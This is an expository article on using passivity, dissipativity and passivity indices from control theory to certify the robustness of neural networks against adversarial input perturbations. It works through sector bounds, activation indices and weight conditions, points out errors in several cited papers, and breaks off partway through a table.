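# Passivity and dissipativity as robustness certificates for neural networks

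## Adversarial perturbations and the energy view of systems

Control engineers call a system dissipative if it can store or lose the energy, or something like energy, that it receives from its surroundings but cannot create any. Passivity, the oldest case, comes from the theory of electrical circuits. Both properties restrict how a system's output can respond to its input, and engineers can often establish them without knowing the system's inner workings in detail. Researchers have applied them to neural networks because a tiny, well-chosen change to a network's input can greatly change its output. A proof that a network is dissipative in the right sense is a robustness certificate, since it limits how much the output can change in response to every input change up to a stated size.

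### Layers, perturbations and gain

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers u, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a bias vector b, and passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function φ, the activation:

y = φ(Wu + b)

The most common activation, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff, 2019) describes the whole network as a cascade, the control engineer's word for systems in series, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights and biases. At inference they stay fixed, and the network only maps inputs to outputs. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

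An adversarial perturbation is a vector Δu that an attacker adds to an input to change a neural network's answer. The usual set-up requires |Δu| ≤ ε, where |·| is the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), because without a limit the attacker could simply swap one picture for another. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Battista Biggio and colleagues first treated such attacks as a security problem, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group described the altered inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named them adversarial examples.

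These perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance, so testing with random noise reveals little about them. Testing with known attacks is more informative but does not prove robustness. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a new defence stops existing attacks, then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens it. Exact verification, which determines whether any perturbation within ε can change the network's answer for a given input, is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the computation it requires grows steeply with network size. A bound that is easy to compute and holds for every perturbation is therefore appealing, even if it is not exact.

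The simplest such bound is on gain. The gain of a map is the smallest number γ for which

|Δy| ≤ γ|Δu|

holds for every pair of inputs, where Δu is the difference between the two inputs and Δy the difference between their outputs. Mathematicians know it as the Lipschitz constant. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and let an attacker change every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice. The norm of that change is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. With a gain of 1, the vector of scores moves by at most 0.28, and if the winning score leads by enough the label cannot change. If the best provable bound is 1,000, the guarantee permits a movement of 280, which for most classifiers is no guarantee at all.

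For one layer, subtracting two pre-activation outputs cancels the bias and leaves WΔu. The matrix W can stretch a vector by at most the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it has gain 1, and the layer's gain is at most the spectral norm of W. Gains multiply in a cascade, so the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the network's gain.

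The product bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Ignoring activations, the product bound is 16, but the two layers together multiply every input by 0.4. Szegedy and colleagues note in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, but large bounds do not show that any do. The usual remedy today is to build networks in which every layer has gain at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales that design to models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

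Another limitation of gain is that it measures only the size of a response, not its direction. The maps y = u and y = −u both have gain 1. Adding each map's output to its input, as the skip connections in many networks do, gives 2u for the first map, which has gain 2, and zero for the second. A bound based only on the two gains must allow for a gain of 2 in both cases. Passivity also accounts for direction, which is the main reason to introduce it.

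### Supply rate, storage and dissipation

The definitions come from systems that evolve in time. Such a system has an input u(t), an output y(t) and an internal state x(t), which holds whatever the system remembers of its past. A supply rate s(u, y) is a function of input and output that counts the energy flowing in per unit of time. A storage function V(x), never negative, assigns an amount of stored energy to each state. The system is dissipative with respect to s if some storage function satisfies the dissipation inequality

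V(x(t₁)) ≤ V(x(t₀)) + ∫ s(u(t), y(t)) dt,

with the integral running from t₀ to t₁, for every starting state, every input signal and every later time t₁. What the system holds at the end is at most what it held at the start plus what came in. Van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, sums this up as no internal creation of energy.

*Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (Willems, 2007) analyzes a small circuit in which a capacitor and an inductor, each in series with a resistor, are connected in parallel between two terminals. The stored energy is ½Cv² + ½Li², where C is the capacitance, v the capacitor's voltage, L the inductance and i the inductor's current. The supply rate is the electrical power delivered, which is the terminal voltage times the current entering the circuit. The time derivative of the stored energy is this power minus two squared terms, one for the heat lost in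 each resistor. Since neither term can be negative, the stored energy cannot grow faster than energy is supplied, so the circuit is dissipative.

The energy in the definition need not be physical. Willems also describes a heated vessel that satisfies the dissipation inequality with temperature as storage and heat flow as supply, and also with the negative of entropy as storage. The term "energy" can therefore be used for a neural network, even though the network has none in the physical sense. The user chooses the supply rate, and each choice expresses a different property.

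Passivity is the choice s(u, y) = u·y, the dot product of input and output. It generalises voltage times current, and it is positive when the output points broadly the same way as the input. It also requires u and y to have the same number of entries, an awkward condition for networks whose layers differ in width; Rahnama and colleagues meet it by padding the smaller side with zeros. A gain of at most γ is the choice s(u, y) = γ²|u|² − |y|², which needs no such matching. So a gain bound is itself a dissipativity statement, and the two approaches belong to one family. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, write the family as

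s(u, y) = yᵀQy + 2yᵀSu + uᵀRu,

with matrices Q, S and R for the user to set. It also contains the sector [a, b], in which y must stay inside the ball with centre ½(a+b)u and radius ½(b−a)|u|. The supply rate for that is (y − au)·(bu − y), and expanding it gives Q = −I, S = ½(a+b)I and R = −abI, where I is the identity matrix. Sivaranjani and colleagues print S without the factor of one half, a slip worth knowing about before copying the formula into code.

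### What remains when the system has no memory

A feedforward network at inference carries nothing over from one input to the next, so it has no state in the sense above. A storage function on a state that never changes is a constant, and it cancels from both sides of the dissipation inequality. The requirement that remains is that the integral of s(u(t), f(u(t))) is never negative, where f is the network's map from input to output. Now hold the input constant at some u for one second. The integral equals s(u, f(u)), so

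s(u, f(u)) ≥ 0 for every u.

Conversely, if this holds at every u, then the integral is non-negative for every signal. The same result follows from van der Schaft's proof that a system is dissipative exactly when its extractable energy is finite for every starting state. If s were negative at a single input, holding that input constant would extract unlimited energy.

The physical counterpart of a feedforward network is a resistor. It stores no energy, and the power it absorbs, R times the square of the current, is non-negative at each instant. Dissipativity for a feedforward network is therefore a pointwise inequality between input and output. Researchers still use the vocabulary of stability and Lyapunov theory (the study of energy-like functions that decrease as a system settles), but proving the inequality for such a network involves no dynamics.

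Some papers instead treat a layer's weights and biases as the state of the system and the training updates as its dynamics. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff, 2019) gives these correspondences in a table. Read literally, they would make a storage function a function of the weights and dissipativity a property of training. The paper then sets the training dynamics aside and analyzes only the layer's map from input to output at given weights. This is reasonable because the weights are fixed during inference, so the clean and perturbed inputs pass through the same ones. The certificates for inference do not use the training analogy.

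### Plain and incremental properties

The pointwise inequality above concerns one input at a time, with input and output both measured from zero, so it is not enough against an attacker who perturbs a nonzero input. Consider the function f(u) = u·sin(1000u). Because a sine never exceeds 1 in size, |f(u)| ≤ |u|, so f lies in the sector [−1, 1] about zero. But near u = 1, the sine rises from 0 to 1 while u grows by only about 0.0016, so the output changes by about 1, more than 600 times the perturbation. On the interval from −1 to 1, the largest ratio of output change to input change is close to 1,000. On the whole line the ratio is unbounded, since the swings steepen as u grows.

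Passivity has the same gap. *On the incremental form of dissipativity* (Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni, 2022) gives the example of nonlinear resistors whose current always has the same sign as the voltage, so they absorb power at every operating point, but whose current falls over some range as the voltage rises. One such resistor has current v³ − 4v² + 5v = v[(v − 2)² + 1] at voltage v. The power it absorbs is v²[(v − 2)² + 1], which is never negative. As the voltage rises from 1 to 1.5, however, the current drops from 2 to 1.875. The change in voltage times the change in current is −0.0625, so the two move in opposite directions even though the device is passive at each point. Engineers use this behaviour in oscillators and memory circuits.

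The incremental form of a property closes the gap by applying the supply rate to differences. A memoryless map is incrementally dissipative if

s(Δu, Δy) ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs.

With the gain supply rate, this becomes the earlier gain bound, |Δy| ≤ γ|Δu|. With the passivity supply rate, it becomes Δu·Δy ≥ 0, which is called monotonicity in optimisation. A change of variables connects the two conditions. Since 4Δu·Δy = |Δu + Δy|² − |Δu − Δy|², a map is incrementally passive exactly when |Δu − Δy| ≤ |Δu + Δy|, which is a gain bound of 1 from the sum of input and output to their difference.

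Only the incremental form concerns adversarial inputs, because an attacker's success depends on how f(u + Δu) differs from f(u), and neither the clean input nor its output is normally near zero. For a linear map, the plain and incremental forms coincide. Sivaranjani and colleagues note that, in general, the incremental property implies the plain one but not the reverse. Even that implication can fail when the map has biases. For example, y = u + 1 is incrementally passive, but at u = −0.5 its output is 0.5, so u·y is negative. The implication holds when zero input gives zero output, or when inputs and outputs are measured relative to some other input and its corresponding output.

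In the *Robust Design* paper, Rahnama and colleagues describe their finite-gain condition as more general than Lipschitz continuity and as allowing discontinuous maps, which makes the meaning of an incremental gain bound unclear. If one γ holds for all pairs of inputs in a region, the condition is Lipschitz continuity on that region and rules out jumps there. If each pair may have its own γ, every function satisfies the condition, so it provides no bound. The first reading is the useful one, perhaps over a limited region such as the range of valid pixel values.

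### Where the ideas come from

The incremental view is the older one. Sepulchre and colleagues trace it to George Zames's 1960 dissertation on feedback systems, in which a system's output influences its input. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) set out gain, positivity (close to what is now passivity) and conicity, which requires the output to stay within a cone around some multiple of the input. He used them to prove that a feedback loop stays bounded under conditions such as a loop gain below one, and gave parallel results for continuity, which concerns differences between signals. Part II (1966) applied the theory to loops with one linear and one nonlinear element, including nonlinearities that lie in a sector.

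In 1972, Jan Willems introduced the storage function and the dissipation inequality, which connected Zames's external description of a system to its internal state. *Dissipative dynamical systems Part II* (Willems, 1972) treated linear systems with quadratic supply rates, for which finding a storage function becomes a linear matrix inequality, a condition on the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix that computers can now check efficiently. Willems later wrote that this is how such inequalities entered control theory. His original theory was not incremental because it measured deviations from a single equilibrium, as did most nonlinear control textbooks of the 1980s and 1990s. Work on adversarial inputs has had to return to the earlier incremental view.

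David Hill and Peter Moylan extended the use of general quadratic supply rates to nonlinear systems later in the 1970s. *A Passivity Measure Of Systems In Cascade Based On Passivity Indices* (Yu and Antsaklis, 2010) also credits them with input strict and output strict passivity, which subtract a multiple of |u|² or of |y|² from the supply rate u·y. Passivity alone does not limit gain (y = 1000u is passive), so robustness depends on the subtracted terms. These multiples are the passivity indices, and *Recent Advances in Analysis and Design of Cyber-physical Systems using Passivity Indices* (Zakeri and Antsaklis, 2019) describes them as measures of how passive a system is, or how far it is from being passive.

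## How two passivity indices define a sector, and what negative values mean

In incremental form, the passivity indices are the two numbers δ and ν in the inequality

Δu·Δy ≥ δ|Δy|² + ν|Δu|²,

which must hold for every pair of inputs. The output index δ multiplies the squared size of the response, and the input index ν multiplies the squared size of the perturbation. With both at zero, the inequality reduces to incremental passivity. Control engineers call a positive index an excess of passivity, because the map then meets a stricter condition than passivity, and a negative index a shortage. Rahnama and colleagues impose this inequality on each layer of a network and then on the whole network. How much it limits an attacker depends on the signs of the two numbers as well as their sizes, and some combinations put no limit on the response at all.

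### From the indices to a ball of responses

Suppose δ is positive. Dividing the inequality by δ and collecting the terms on one side gives

|Δy|² − (1/δ)Δu·Δy + (ν/δ)|Δu|² ≤ 0.

The first two terms are the beginning of a square. Adding |Δu|²/(4δ²) to both sides and moving the ν term to the right completes it:

|Δy − Δu/(2δ)|² ≤ [(1 − 4δν)/(4δ²)] |Δu|².

The response therefore lies in a ball whose centre is Δu/(2δ), a scaled copy of the perturbation, and whose radius is √(1 − 4δν)/(2δ) times |Δu|. This is the sector [a, b] with slopes

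a = (1 − √(1 − 4δν))/(2δ) and b = (1 + √(1 − 4δν))/(2δ).

When input and output are single numbers, the ball is an interval, and the allowed pairs (Δu, Δy) fill the double cone between two lines through the origin with slopes a and b. Sharf and Zelazo (2019) use this link between indices and cones to find which transformations of input and output turn a shortage of passivity into an excess.

The slopes add up to 1/δ and their product is ν/δ, so the way back is

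δ = 1/(a + b) and ν = ab/(a + b).

McCourt and Antsaklis (2009), in *Connection Between the Passivity Index and Conic Systems*, start from the cone, which they credit to Zames, and expand the square to derive the passivity indices. Rahnama and colleagues use the same derivation for neural networks.

The point of the ball farthest from zero lies in the direction of Δu, at a distance of b|Δu| (the centre's distance plus the radius), so the gain is at most b. No smaller bound follows from δ and ν alone, because the map y = bu satisfies the inequality with equality. For example, with δ = 0.5 and ν = 0.375, the slopes are 0.5 and 1.5, so a perturbation of size 0.28 produces a response of size between 0.14 and 0.42.

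The square root requires δν ≤ 1/4. At equality, the ball shrinks to a point and the map must multiply every perturbation by 1/(2δ). If both indices are positive and δν > 1/4, no map satisfies the inequality for any nonzero perturbation. *Passivity and Dissipativity of a System and its Approximation* (Xia, Antsaklis and Gupta, 2012) proves the same limit by expanding a nonnegative square that combines input and output. The limit also follows from the angle between perturbation and response. When both indices are positive, δ|Δy|² + ν|Δu|² is at least 2√(δν)|Δu||Δy|, so the cosine of that angle is at least 2√(δν). Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, δν cannot exceed 1/4.

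### The sign of the input index

Because the slopes add up to 1/δ, the gain bound is b = 1/δ − a. If ν = 0, then a = 0 and the bound is 1/δ. This is a standard result about output strict passivity, and *Introduction to Passivity-based Control* (2026) gives it in that form. It follows from δ|Δy|² ≤ Δu·Δy ≤ |Δu||Δy|, since dividing by δ|Δy| leaves |Δy| ≤ |Δu|/δ. When ν is positive, a > 0 and the bound is lower than 1/δ.

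A negative ν makes the lower slope a negative and raises the gain bound above 1/δ. For example, δ = 1 and ν = −2 give slopes of −1 and 2. The map y = 2u satisfies the inequality, since Δu·Δy and the right-hand side, 4|Δu|² − 2|Δu|², both equal 2|Δu|². Its gain is 2, twice 1/δ. The map y = −u also satisfies the inequality, so the response may point directly against the perturbation. In general, when ν is negative, the ball of possible responses contains zero in its interior, so the response can take any direction, although its size remains bounded.

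Rahnama and colleagues' first theorem is that a positive δ gives a gain of 1/δ, with no condition on ν, although they explicitly allow ν to be negative. The map y = 2u is a counterexample. The theorem is correct for ν ≥ 0, but for ν < 0 the bound should be b.

Their later bound for a whole network, √(1/δ² + 2ν/δ) with both indices positive, is valid but loose. It is larger than 1/δ and grows with ν, whereas the exact bound shrinks. The formula has a natural use when ν is negative, if ν is replaced by |ν|. For the pair (1, −2), it then gives √5, or about 2.24, while the exact bound is 2.

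A positive ν also has an effect that is easy to overlook in work on robustness. If δ is not negative, then |Δu||Δy| ≥ Δu·Δy ≥ ν|Δu|², and so

|Δy| ≥ ν|Δu|.

Xia and colleagues derive the same lower bound in one of their proofs. It requires the output to change by at least a fixed proportion of any change in the input. A constant map, which is the least sensitive map possible, satisfies the inequality with any δ but with no positive ν. Rahnama and colleagues recommend making both indices positive where possible because, they argue, this gives a tighter bound. For a given δ it does, but partly by excluding small responses, which a defender has no reason to exclude.

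A positive ν is usually impossible for a classifier. A network that maps 784 pixel values continuously to ten scores always gives some different inputs the same output, and padding the scores with zeros does not change this. Yet Rahnama and colleagues assign a three-layer digit classifier the overall indices δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28. With those values, every response would be between 0.53 and 0.59 times the size of the perturbation and within about 3.3 degrees of its direction. No network with ten scores can behave that way over all images, so these cannot be the network's true indices.

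### The sign of the output index

With δ = 0, the inequality becomes Δu·Δy ≥ ν|Δu|². This sets a minimum for the part of the response that lies along the perturbation, but it doesn't limit the size of the response. For example, the map that rotates a vector in the plane by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by 1,000 has a gain of 1,000. It is still passive, because the response is always perpendicular to the perturbation, which makes Δu·Δy zero. The matrix of this map is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) uses nonzero matrices of this kind to distinguish passivity from output strict passivity. A positive ν doesn't limit the gain either, since y = 1000u satisfies the inequality with ν = 1.

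When δ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the response must lie on or outside a ball whose centre is on the opposite side of zero from Δu. Arbitrarily large responses are always allowed. If both indices are negative and their product exceeds 1/4, the inequality holds for every pair of vectors and so places no constraint on the response. For this reason, Sharf, Jain and Zelazo (2019), in *A Geometric Method for Passivation and Cooperative Control of Equilibrium-Independent Passive-Short Systems*, include the condition δν < 1/4 in their definition. They point out that without it, either every memoryless map would qualify or no system would.

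A certificate with δ ≤ 0 is therefore useless against an attacker, but it does not show that the network is fragile. Lowering either index makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so a negative value may only mean that the analysis was weak. Even the best possible δ can be very negative for a robust map. For example, the map y = −0.01u shrinks every perturbation a hundredfold, but with ν fixed at zero, the inequality becomes −0.01|Δu|² ≥ 0.0001δ|Δu|², which requires δ ≤ −100. The map has this large shortage of passivity because its output change, though small, is in the opposite direction to the input change.

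### Gain bounds and the (Q, S, R) supply rate

Allowing ν to be negative rescues that example. Let a map have gain L and equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and choose any positive δ. The dot product Δu·Δy is never below −L|Δu|², and δ|Δy|² is never above δL²|Δu|². Subtracting gives

Δu·Δy − δ|Δy|² ≥ −(L + δL²)|Δu|²,

so the map satisfies the index inequality with ν = −(L + δL²). No larger ν works for every map with gain L, because y = −Lu gives equality.

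Converting these indices back into slopes shows what the detour costs. The quantity under the square root is

1 − 4δν = 1 + 4δL + 4δ²L² = (1 + 2δL)²,

which makes the slopes a = −L and b = L + 1/δ. A map with known gain L thus comes back with a bound of L + 1/δ. For y = −0.01u and δ = 100, ν is −0.02 and the recovered bound is 0.02, twice the true gain. Raising δ to 10,000 lowers ν to −1.01 and brings the bound down to 0.0101. The excess vanishes only in the limit where δ goes to infinity and ν to minus infinity.

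A proof of "some positive δ and some ν" therefore shows only that the gain is finite. Sharf and colleagues accordingly count finite-gain systems among those with a pair of indices. The only useful information in such a certificate is the actual values, specifically b.

The general quadratic supply rate, yᵀQy + 2yᵀSu + uᵀRu applied to differences, avoids the detour. The index inequality is the case Q = −δI, S = ½I and R = −νI. Multiplying a supply rate by a positive number does not change which maps satisfy it, so dividing by δ gives an equivalent rate with Q = −I, S = I/(2δ) and R = −(ν/δ)I. For a map with gain L and the ν above, R equals (L² + L/δ)I. As δ grows, S tends to zero and R to L²I, which gives the supply rate for a pure gain bound. *Passivity and Passivity Indices of Nonlinear Systems Under Operational Limitations using Approximations* (Zakeri and Antsaklis, 2019) states this rate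 directly as Q = −I, S = 0, R = γ²I. Two finite indices cannot express it, because they fix S at ½I before any rescaling. A pure gain bound corresponds to the slope sector [−γ, γ], where a + b is zero and δ = 1/(a + b) is therefore undefined.

Completing the square works here too. With Q = −I, the condition becomes

|Δy − SΔu|² ≤ Δuᵀ(R + SᵀS)Δu.

The matrix S sets the centre of the allowed responses, and R + SᵀS limits how far they can be from it. The gain is at most the spectral norm of S plus the square root of the largest eigenvalue of R + SᵀS. Since S can be rectangular, this form also works for layers whose input and output widths differ, without padding.

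Setting S to zero discards the information about direction. Scholl (2026), in *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability*, recommends choosing the sector that best fits the function. For an increasing function, [0, b] excludes half of what [−b, b] admits. The narrower sector helps when the map is one part of a larger system. For a single map with known b, the choice makes no difference to an attacker, because the largest possible response is the same under both sectors.

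### Indices of common activations

For an activation applied to each entry separately, the slopes a and b are the smallest and largest values of its derivative (or the limits the derivative approaches). The ratio Δy/Δu for any two inputs then lies between a and b, so (Δy − aΔu)(bΔu − Δy) ≥ 0 for each entry. Adding these inequalities over the entries gives the vector sector [a, b], so the indices do not depend on the width of the layer. *ECLipsE* (2024), a method for bounding the gain of deep networks, starts from the same entry-by-entry condition but gives each entry its own non-negative weight, which retains information that is lost in the plain sum.

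| Activation | Slopes | δ | ν | Exact gain b | 1/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope α below zero (0 < α < 1) | α to 1 | 1/(1 + α) | α/(1 + α) | 1 | 1 + α |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Softmax | 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GELU | −0.129 to 1.129 | 1 | −0.146 | 1.129 | 1 |

The constants for sigmoid and softmax are 0.25 and 0.5, although well-known papers give both as 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the smaller values and confirm them numerically. Using a slope range of 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, as *ECLipsE* does, is safe but overstates its gain fourfold. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has no single slope because each output depends on every input. Its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric, so its eigenvalues, which lie between 0 and 0.5,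 can take the place of slopes.

GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Its derivative g(x) satisfies g(−x) = 1 − g(x), and Luo and colleagues show that the extremes lie at x = ±√2, with a maximum of about 1.1289, so the minimum is about −0.1289. The two slopes sum to 1, which gives δ = 1, and their product gives ν ≈ −0.146. GELU therefore has the same output index as ReLU but a slight shortage at the input, which comes from the region below about −0.75, where the function falls as its input rises. The mistaken theorem, which takes the gain to be 1/δ, would give 1 instead of 1.129. Repeated at each of 12 layers, that error would make a product bound too small by a factor of more than four.

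Leaky ReLU has a positive ν, which means only that it still responds to negative inputs, while ReLU does not. Both activations have an exact gain of 1, so the indices provide no evidence that leaky ReLU is more robust, although Rahnama and colleagues take its positive ν in the sector picture as support for that view. Training might still go better with one than with the other.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes gain bounds from semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices, as based on slope limits of this kind, and considers the two extremes. If the slope is fixed at 1, the activation is linear, which corresponds to δ = ν = ½ and a product of exactly 1/4. If the slope can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the limits give only a gain bound, for which no finite indices exist.

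Some activations used in networks with a guaranteed gain of 1 belong to that second extreme. MaxMin takes its entries in pairs and puts the larger one first. If the second entry is larger, MaxMin swaps the two, so adding a small t to the first and subtracting t from the second changes the output by −t and +t, which is exactly −Δu. For entries already in order, the output changes by +Δu. The tightest sector is therefore [−1, 1], and an index pair with output index δ cannot prove a gain bound below 1 + 1/δ. *LipSDP*, the best-known matrix-inequality method, has a related limitation because it assumes slopes between 0 and 1 for each entry. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) reports that rewriting MaxMin in terms of ReLUs and applying LipSDP directly fails to recover MaxMin's gain of 1. The paper derives new quadratic constraints for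 such activations.

Indices can also improve when the inputs stay within a known range. On inputs between −2 and 2, the sigmoid's slope never drops below about 0.105, so ν rises from zero to about 0.074. Zakeri and Antsaklis study the same effect in systems with memory. In one of their examples, the output index is 0.35 when the state stays within 2.47 of zero, but it falls as that region widens and eventually turns negative. Indices measured or proved on one region give no guarantee for inputs outside it.

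### Separate indices, joint indices and a rival convention

Zakeri and Antsaklis define the output index as the largest δ that works with ν = 0, and the input index as the largest ν that works with δ = 0. For leaky ReLU with α = 0.1, these are 1 and 0.1 respectively. The two values do not hold jointly, because the joint inequality would require 1 ≥ 1 + 0.1 where the slope is 1. Xia and colleagues warn about this problem in general and use the term "passivity levels" for pairs that do hold jointly.

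For an activation whose slopes fill the range from a to b, only δ = 1/(a + b) with its matching ν recovers both a and b. A larger δ, paired with its best ν, still gives b exactly but makes the lower slope too low. For example, ReLU with δ = 2 requires ν = −1, which gives the sector [−0.5, 1] instead of [0, 1]. A smaller δ, again with its best ν, gives a exactly but overstates b. Someone who needs only the gain can therefore choose δ too large without harm, but not too small.

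Many control papers use a different joint inequality,

(1 + ρν)u·y ≥ ρ|y|² + ν|u|²,

where ρ is the output index. McCourt and Antsaklis derive it by dividing the cone inequality by b instead of by a + b, which makes ρ = 1/b and ν = a. Zakeri and Antsaklis also use it in their survey. Its appeal is that, for a map whose slopes run from a ≥ 0 to b, the two separately defined indices hold jointly, thanks to the extra factor on the left.

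Using indices from one convention in the other's formulas can give an invalid gain bound. In this second form, leaky ReLU with α = 0.1 has ρ = 1 and ν = 0.1. Substituting those values into the formula for b in the first form gives a gain bound of 0.887, which is below the true gain of 1. The correct indices for the first form are δ = 0.909 and ν = 0.091. The symbols don't reliably show which index is meant either, since Xia and colleagues use ρ for the output index in their definitions and for the input index a few lines later.

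### Matrix-valued indices

A single pair of numbers describes every direction by the worst one. Image classifiers are usually far more sensitive to some perturbations than to others of the same size, so this can waste much of what an analysis has established. Ru, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-Valued Passivity Indices*, replace the two numbers with symmetric matrices. They work with inputs and outputs measured from an equilibrium. Applied to differences, with D as the output matrix and N as the input matrix, their condition becomes

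Δu·Δy ≥ ΔyᵀDΔy + ΔuᵀNΔu.

The eigenvectors of D and N are the directions in which the map has an excess or a shortage of passivity, and the eigenvalues measure how much. One matrix can have both positive and negative eigenvalues. The scalar version uses only the smallest eigenvalue of each matrix as its index, so it loses the other eigenvalues and the directions. If every eigenvalue of D is positive, completing the square gives an ellipsoid of allowed responses centred at ½D⁻¹Δu, in place of the scalar version's ball.

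Suppose a map doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1. It satisfies the condition with N = 0 and a diagonal D with entries 0.5 and 10. The scalar index is 0.5, which allows a response of up to twice the perturbation in any direction. For a perturbation of the second coordinate alone, the matrix version limits the response to about 0.23 times the perturbation. The true factor is 0.1, so the ellipsoid still overestimates the response, but by much less than the scalar bound does.

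There is generally no single best matrix index, because two symmetric matrices may each be larger in a different direction. Ru and colleagues propose maximising either the sum of the eigenvalues or the smallest eigenvalue, and compute both with linear matrix inequalities for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, they note that the important directions change with the operating point, and a matrix that holds everywhere is limited in each direction by the worst point. A network whose sensitive directions differ from image to image would therefore lose much of the benefit unless the analysis covered only a small region around each image. Their supply rate also fixes S at ½I, so even matrix-valued indices reach a pure gain bound only in the limit.

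## When a single layer is sector bounded

The sector of an activation can be read off its slopes, but a layer also multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Take y = φ(Wu + b) and two inputs that differ by Δu. The bias cancels, so the pre-activations (the entries of Wu + b) differ by WΔu. The activation multiplies each of these entries by some number between its smallest slope α and its largest slope β. With those numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D,

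Δy = D W Δu.

D depends on the pair of inputs. For ReLU, an entry of D is 1 if the corresponding unit is active (has a positive pre-activation) at both inputs, 0 if it is inactive at both, and between 0 and 1 if it is active at only one.

### How the weights change the sector

The activation's sector relates Δy to WΔu, but a certificate for the layer must relate Δy to Δu. With W = −I and ReLU, any output that changes moves in the opposite direction to its input, so the layer's sector is [−1, 0], although ReLU's is [0, 1]. If W rotates the plane by 90 degrees, Δy is perpendicular to Δu when both units are active.

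A layer may not inherit its activation's sector bound even when both W and the activation are passive. Let W be the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.1 and 1.9, so Δu·WΔu is positive for every nonzero Δu, and ReLU is incrementally passive. Suppose the first unit is active and the second inactive at both inputs. The perturbation Δu = (1, −2) gives WΔu = (−0.8, −1.1), so Δu·WΔu is 1.4, with the second entry contributing 2.2. ReLU removes that entry, which leaves Δy = (−0.8, 0) and makes Δu·Δy equal to −0.8.

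The same thing happens in nearly every ReLU layer. If W is invertible, some inputs activate only unit i. Between two such inputs, Δu·Δy is the i-th entry of Δu times the dot product of Δu with the i-th row of W. If that row has a nonzero entry outside position i, some Δu makes the product negative. So an invertible ReLU layer is incrementally passive only if W is diagonal with positive entries. Any invertible ReLU layer that mixes its inputs has a shortage of passivity, and with δ ≥ 0 its ν must be negative.

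### Conditions on the weights

The crudest valid condition uses only the layer's gain, which is at most L = β‖W‖ when no slope exceeds β in size. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. A map with gain L satisfies the index inequality for any positive δ if ν is at most −(L + δL²). Solving for L, a chosen pair with δ > 0 and ν < 0 is guaranteed when

β‖W‖ ≤ (√(1 + 4δ|ν|) − 1)/(2δ).

The right-hand side is |a|, the absolute value of the sector's lower slope. No weaker bound on the spectral norm alone would suffice, because a multiple of −I meets this one with equality.

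A better condition also uses the direction of W. For ReLU, Δy lies in the ball with centre ½WΔu and radius ½|WΔu|. By the triangle inequality, the layer then lies in the sector with centre c and radius r if

‖W − 2cI‖ + ‖W‖ ≤ 2r.

*Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* (2018) proves a norm condition of this type for chains of layers. The goal is "averaged" maps, meaning maps in a sector [1 − 2t, 1] for some t between 0 and 1.

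The third condition is a linear matrix inequality, and it treats each unit separately. For slopes between 0 and 1, every entry satisfies Δyᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0, where Δv = WΔu. Give each unit a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, put the weights in a diagonal matrix Λ, and add up:

ΔyᵀΛ(WΔu − Δy) ≥ 0.

Now suppose that

Δu·Δy − δ|Δy|² − ν|Δu|² ≥ ΔyᵀΛ(WΔu − Δy)

for all vectors Δu and Δy, including pairs the layer can never produce. For the pairs it does produce, the right-hand side is non-negative, so the index inequality holds. The supposition is true exactly when the matrix

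[ −2νI, I − WᵀΛ ; I − ΛW, 2Λ − 2δI ]

has no negative eigenvalue (the semicolon separates its two rows of blocks). Its entries are linear in Λ, δ and ν, so a solver can search over all three. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, state this test for any supply rate of the (Q, S, R) family. The version for a general slope range appears in the work of Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity*. It adds 2αβWᵀΛW to the top-left block and multiplies ΛW and its transpose by α + β.

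For ReLU, the top-left block requires ν ≤ 0. At ν = 0 the off-diagonal blocks must be zero, so ΛW = I and W is diagonal with positive diagonal entries, as in the direct argument.

The three conditions give very different results for the 2 × 2 matrix above with ReLU. The table uses δ = 0.763, which minimizes the gain bound from the matrix inequality.

| Condition | ν | Sector |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm alone | −4.655 | [−1.90, 3.21] |
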